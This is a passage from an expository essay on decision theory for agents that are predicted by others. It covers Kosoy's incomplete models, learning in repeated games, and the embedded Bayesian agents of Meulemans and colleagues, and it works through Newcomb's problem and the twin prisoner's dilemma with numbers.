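Philosophers and Kosoy disagree about whether an agent can face Newcomb's problem only once. Philosophers stipulate that the agent knows how the predictor works. Kosoy asks how the agent learned this, and if it learned from repeated experience, the problem is no longer a single choice.

### Incomplete models

An agent may also never learn a full model of the predictor from experience, because the predictor can be more complicated than the agent. Kosoy therefore proposes that agents should learn incomplete models, which specify some things and leave others open. An incomplete model corresponds to the set of all probability distributions consistent with what it specifies. The agent evaluates each policy by its lowest expected utility across the distributions in this set, then picks the policy with the highest minimum.

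Evidential decision theory does badly in Kosoy's blackmail example. A house may have termites. A reliable predictor sends the owner a letter demanding money in only two cases: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. An owner who receives the letter and pays can therefore be sure that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays, even though paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

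Suppose that termites come with probability 0.01 and cost a million, and that the letter demands 1,000. An owner who always refuses loses 10,000 on average. An owner who always pays gets the letter whenever there are no termites, and loses 10,990. Now compare two incomplete models that the owner might learn:

- According to the first, termites come with probability 0.01 whatever the owner does. It makes no claim about when letters arrive. By refusing, the owner can guarantee an average loss of no more than 10,000.
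- According to the second, there are never termites when the owner pays. This also fits everything the owner observes. But it doesn't guarantee that a letter will arrive, and without a letter there is nothing to pay, so the owner could still lose the full million.

An agent of this kind eventually does at least as well as the guarantee of any true model it can learn. The first model guarantees the owner a loss of no more than 10,000, and keeping the loss that low requires refusing. The second guarantees too little to affect what the owner ends up doing.

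The same rule can represent an environment that depends on the agent's policy. For each policy the agent might follow, one writes down an environment in which the predictor expects that policy, and adds a fictitious infinite reward if the agent ever departs from it. The agent then judges each of its policies by the worst environment in the set. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, there are two environments:

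| | Predictor expects one box, so it is full | Predictor expects both, so it is empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | Infinite | 1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both | Infinite | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent takes one box. It never receives the infinite reward, which serves only to keep a wrong prediction from being the worst case. The worst case is therefore the environment in which the predictor is right. (A large finite reward would often work too, but it could be too small if the agent would depart from the prediction only in an unlikely or distant situation.) For a buyer who plans to wait and then choose correctly, the worst case is the seller who expects this and withdraws with probability 0.8. Waiting is then worth 5, so she buys now. The calculation assumes that she carries out her policy exactly, so it again sets $q=1$.

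Writing down such a set does not explain how an agent would come to believe in it. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor pays according to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, and Kosoy concedes that she doesn't see how an agent could learn this from observation. If the agent could commit in advance, it could observe how the predictor responds to its commitments. Demski worried that the agent would make foolish commitments before it knew enough, and be stuck with them. Kosoy answered that commitments should expire. She also said she wasn't convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve this problem.

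### Agents that predict one another

The seller has so far followed a fixed rule. If he is also learning, he and the buyer each choose based on what they expect the other to do, so each has to predict the other's predictions. Kosoy thought that the first goal for such agents should be to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the others'.

Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others. The players must also know their own payoffs and see every move. The grain-of-truth condition is hard to meet for several players at once.

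A small set of strategies can meet this requirement. Wyeth and colleagues describe Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Under each strategy in the set, a player cooperates until a chosen round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for good. A player who expects her opponent to defect first in round 10 will want to start defecting in round 9, which is also a strategy in the set. So the best response to any beliefs about which of these strategies the opponent is using is also in the set. But the players consider almost no other strategies, and they already know the game.

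Having the players consider larger sets of strategies leads to a regress. Suppose the first player's best response is not among the strategies the second player considers. The second player can add it, but this changes her beliefs and may change her own best response to something the first player has not considered. If he adds that, his best response may change too. The set of all strategies leaves nothing out, but it is too large for a prior to give each strategy a probability above zero. Letting the players run each other's programs doesn't help either, because each program would start by running the other, and neither would finish.

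Matching pennies shows why the regress can be hard to stop. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If each correctly predicted the other's next move and made the best reply, the coins would have to both match and differ. So the players can predict each other accurately only if they randomise. But a player is willing to randomise only when both moves look equally good, and even then expected utility theory doesn't require randomising. John Nachbar, and later Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved general results of this kind. Roughly, Nachbar showed that if players can learn to predict a varied enough range of strategies, their own best responses may fall outside that range.

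Reflective oracles get around these results by answering at random only when a definite answer would contradict itself. Wyeth and colleagues use them to prove Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion for a set that contains every computable strategy. When the players don't know the game either, the proof requires each player to experiment by occasionally drawing a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true.

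Without experiment, false beliefs about untried acts can last forever. A buyer who wrongly believes that the seller would withdraw if made to wait, for example, never waits and so never finds out. Kalai and Lehrer called such a situation a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best given her beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. They proved that in repeated games where the players know their payoffs and see every move, a subjective equilibrium leads to the same behaviour as some Nash equilibrium. In 1995 they showed that this need not be true in general.

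### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues let an agent's beliefs about itself and about others affect one another. Their embedded Bayesian agent considers a range of "universes". Each universe gives probabilities for the agent's own acts and for its percepts, which may include what other agents do. The agent revises the weights of the universes after each percept and each of its own acts. To value an act, it conditions on that act, as in Everitt and colleagues' action-evidential value.

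Whether this changes anything depends on the starting weights. If the weight of each universe is the product of the weights of the agent's policy and its surroundings, the agent's acts are no evidence about other agents, and it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent. If universes in which other agents resemble it get extra weight, its acts are also evidence about theirs. Meulemans and colleagues think the extra weight is reasonable because similar agents are common. Several AI systems may come from one base model, and separate agents may find the same solution to a problem. A universe with two copies of one agent also has a description about half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that gives more weight to short descriptions will give more weight to copies.

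The agent can plan in two ways. It can search for the best policy over its whole future and ignore its self-model, which sets $q=1$. Or it can search only over its next few actions and use its self-model to predict what it will do after that, as Self-AIXI does. In the second case, it learns $q$ from experience, and what it learns about itself can also change what it expects of others.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

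The standard test is a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of an agent. These are the payoffs to the agent itself:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Let $c$ be the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent does, and $d$ the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent defects. Cooperating is worth $2c$, and defecting is worth $3d+(1-d)=1+2d$, so the agent should cooperate if $c-d$ is more than one half. If the agent knows the twin is a copy, $c=1$ and $d=0$, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. If the agent thinks its choice is no evidence about the twin's, $c$ and $d$ are equal and defecting is always worth 1 more.

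The agents may have to find out that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy, and otherwise thinks that the other's policy was drawn independently from a known range. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy from this range would defect $k$ times in a row against an opponent that also defects. After $k$ rounds in which both have defected, the probability that the other is a copy is

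$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m_k}$$

This is also the value of $c-d$, since the agent's choice gives it no evidence about an independent opponent. Each agent therefore cooperates once the probability passes one half, which happens when $\alpha$ exceeds $m_k/(1+m_k)$.

Suppose that $\alpha=0.2$ and that $m_k$ is 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125 for $k$ from 0 to 3. Each round in which both agents defect raises the probability of a copy, from 0.2 to about 0.31, 0.43 and then 0.54, so they defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth. If $m_k$ never fell below 0.1, agents with $\alpha$ below about 0.09 would defect forever. Whether identical agents end up cooperating or defecting can therefore depend entirely on the prior they started with.

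Meulemans and colleagues call the result a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including what it infers about others from its own acts, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every act some probability. When an agent's acts are no evidence about the others, their result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's.

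The equilibrium depends on beliefs about acts that nobody takes. Once both agents are certain to cooperate, neither observes what would follow if it defected. To define the missing belief, Meulemans and colleagues suppose that with probability $1-\varepsilon$ both agents cooperate, and with a small probability $\varepsilon$ both defect. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the agent continues to believe that if it defected, its twin would too. But one could instead let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the agent defects alone. It would then expect 3 from defecting, and cooperation would no longer be its best response. Both beliefs fit a record of unbroken cooperation equally well.

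In a stricter version, the embedded equilibrium, all players share one account of what would happen if any of them acted differently. The account can reflect known facts, such as that two players are relatives or run the same program. Because it is shared, players can't hold private or conflicting beliefs about untried acts, but someone outside the game has to supply it, as the modeller did in Everitt and colleagues' framework.

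### The causal theorist's objection

A causal theorist will say that cooperating with a twin is still a mistake, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the twin's, and the agent gets 1 more by defecting whatever the twin does. The embedded agents' own beliefs support this objection. In every universe they consider for the repeated game, the players choose independently, given what has happened so far. An embedded agent therefore cooperates even though it accepts that it would get 1 more by defecting in every universe it might be in.

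Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using the evidential value. It makes new forms of cooperation possible, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason would persuade her, because defectors also wish that both players would cooperate, and the way a system is trained does not determine what it ought to do.

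A better reply is that the causal theorist also makes an assumption. Any account of what would happen if an agent did otherwise has to specify what else would change. Ordinary game theory assumes that everyone else's policy would stay the same. That is impossible for two copies of one deterministic program with the same input. In Meulemans and colleagues' account, an agent that acts unexpectedly infers that it is in a different universe, where its twin also acts differently. They write that embedded agents "act as if their actions decide which universe they live in".

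This reply is strongest for exact copies, and even there the causal theorist can answer that an agent sure to match its twin need not have any influence over it. For agents that are merely similar, the agent needs some basis for the size of $c-d$, and a prior that overstates the similarity will lower its payoff. Suppose the agent with $\alpha=0.2$ meets an opponent that always defects. After three rounds of mutual defection, it concludes that it has probably met a copy, so it cooperates in the fourth and gets 0 instead of 1. It now knows that the opponent is not a copy and defects from then on, so it loses only 1 from the mistake.

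Self-AIXI can learn about acts it would otherwise avoid by occasionally acting at random, but this might not settle the dispute. If two cooperating twins each defect at random now and then, independently of each other, each will find that defecting usually brings 3. Each may then conclude that defecting is better, unless its hypotheses distinguish a random defection from a deliberate one. If both twins defect for this reason, each will get 1 instead of the 2 they got by cooperating.
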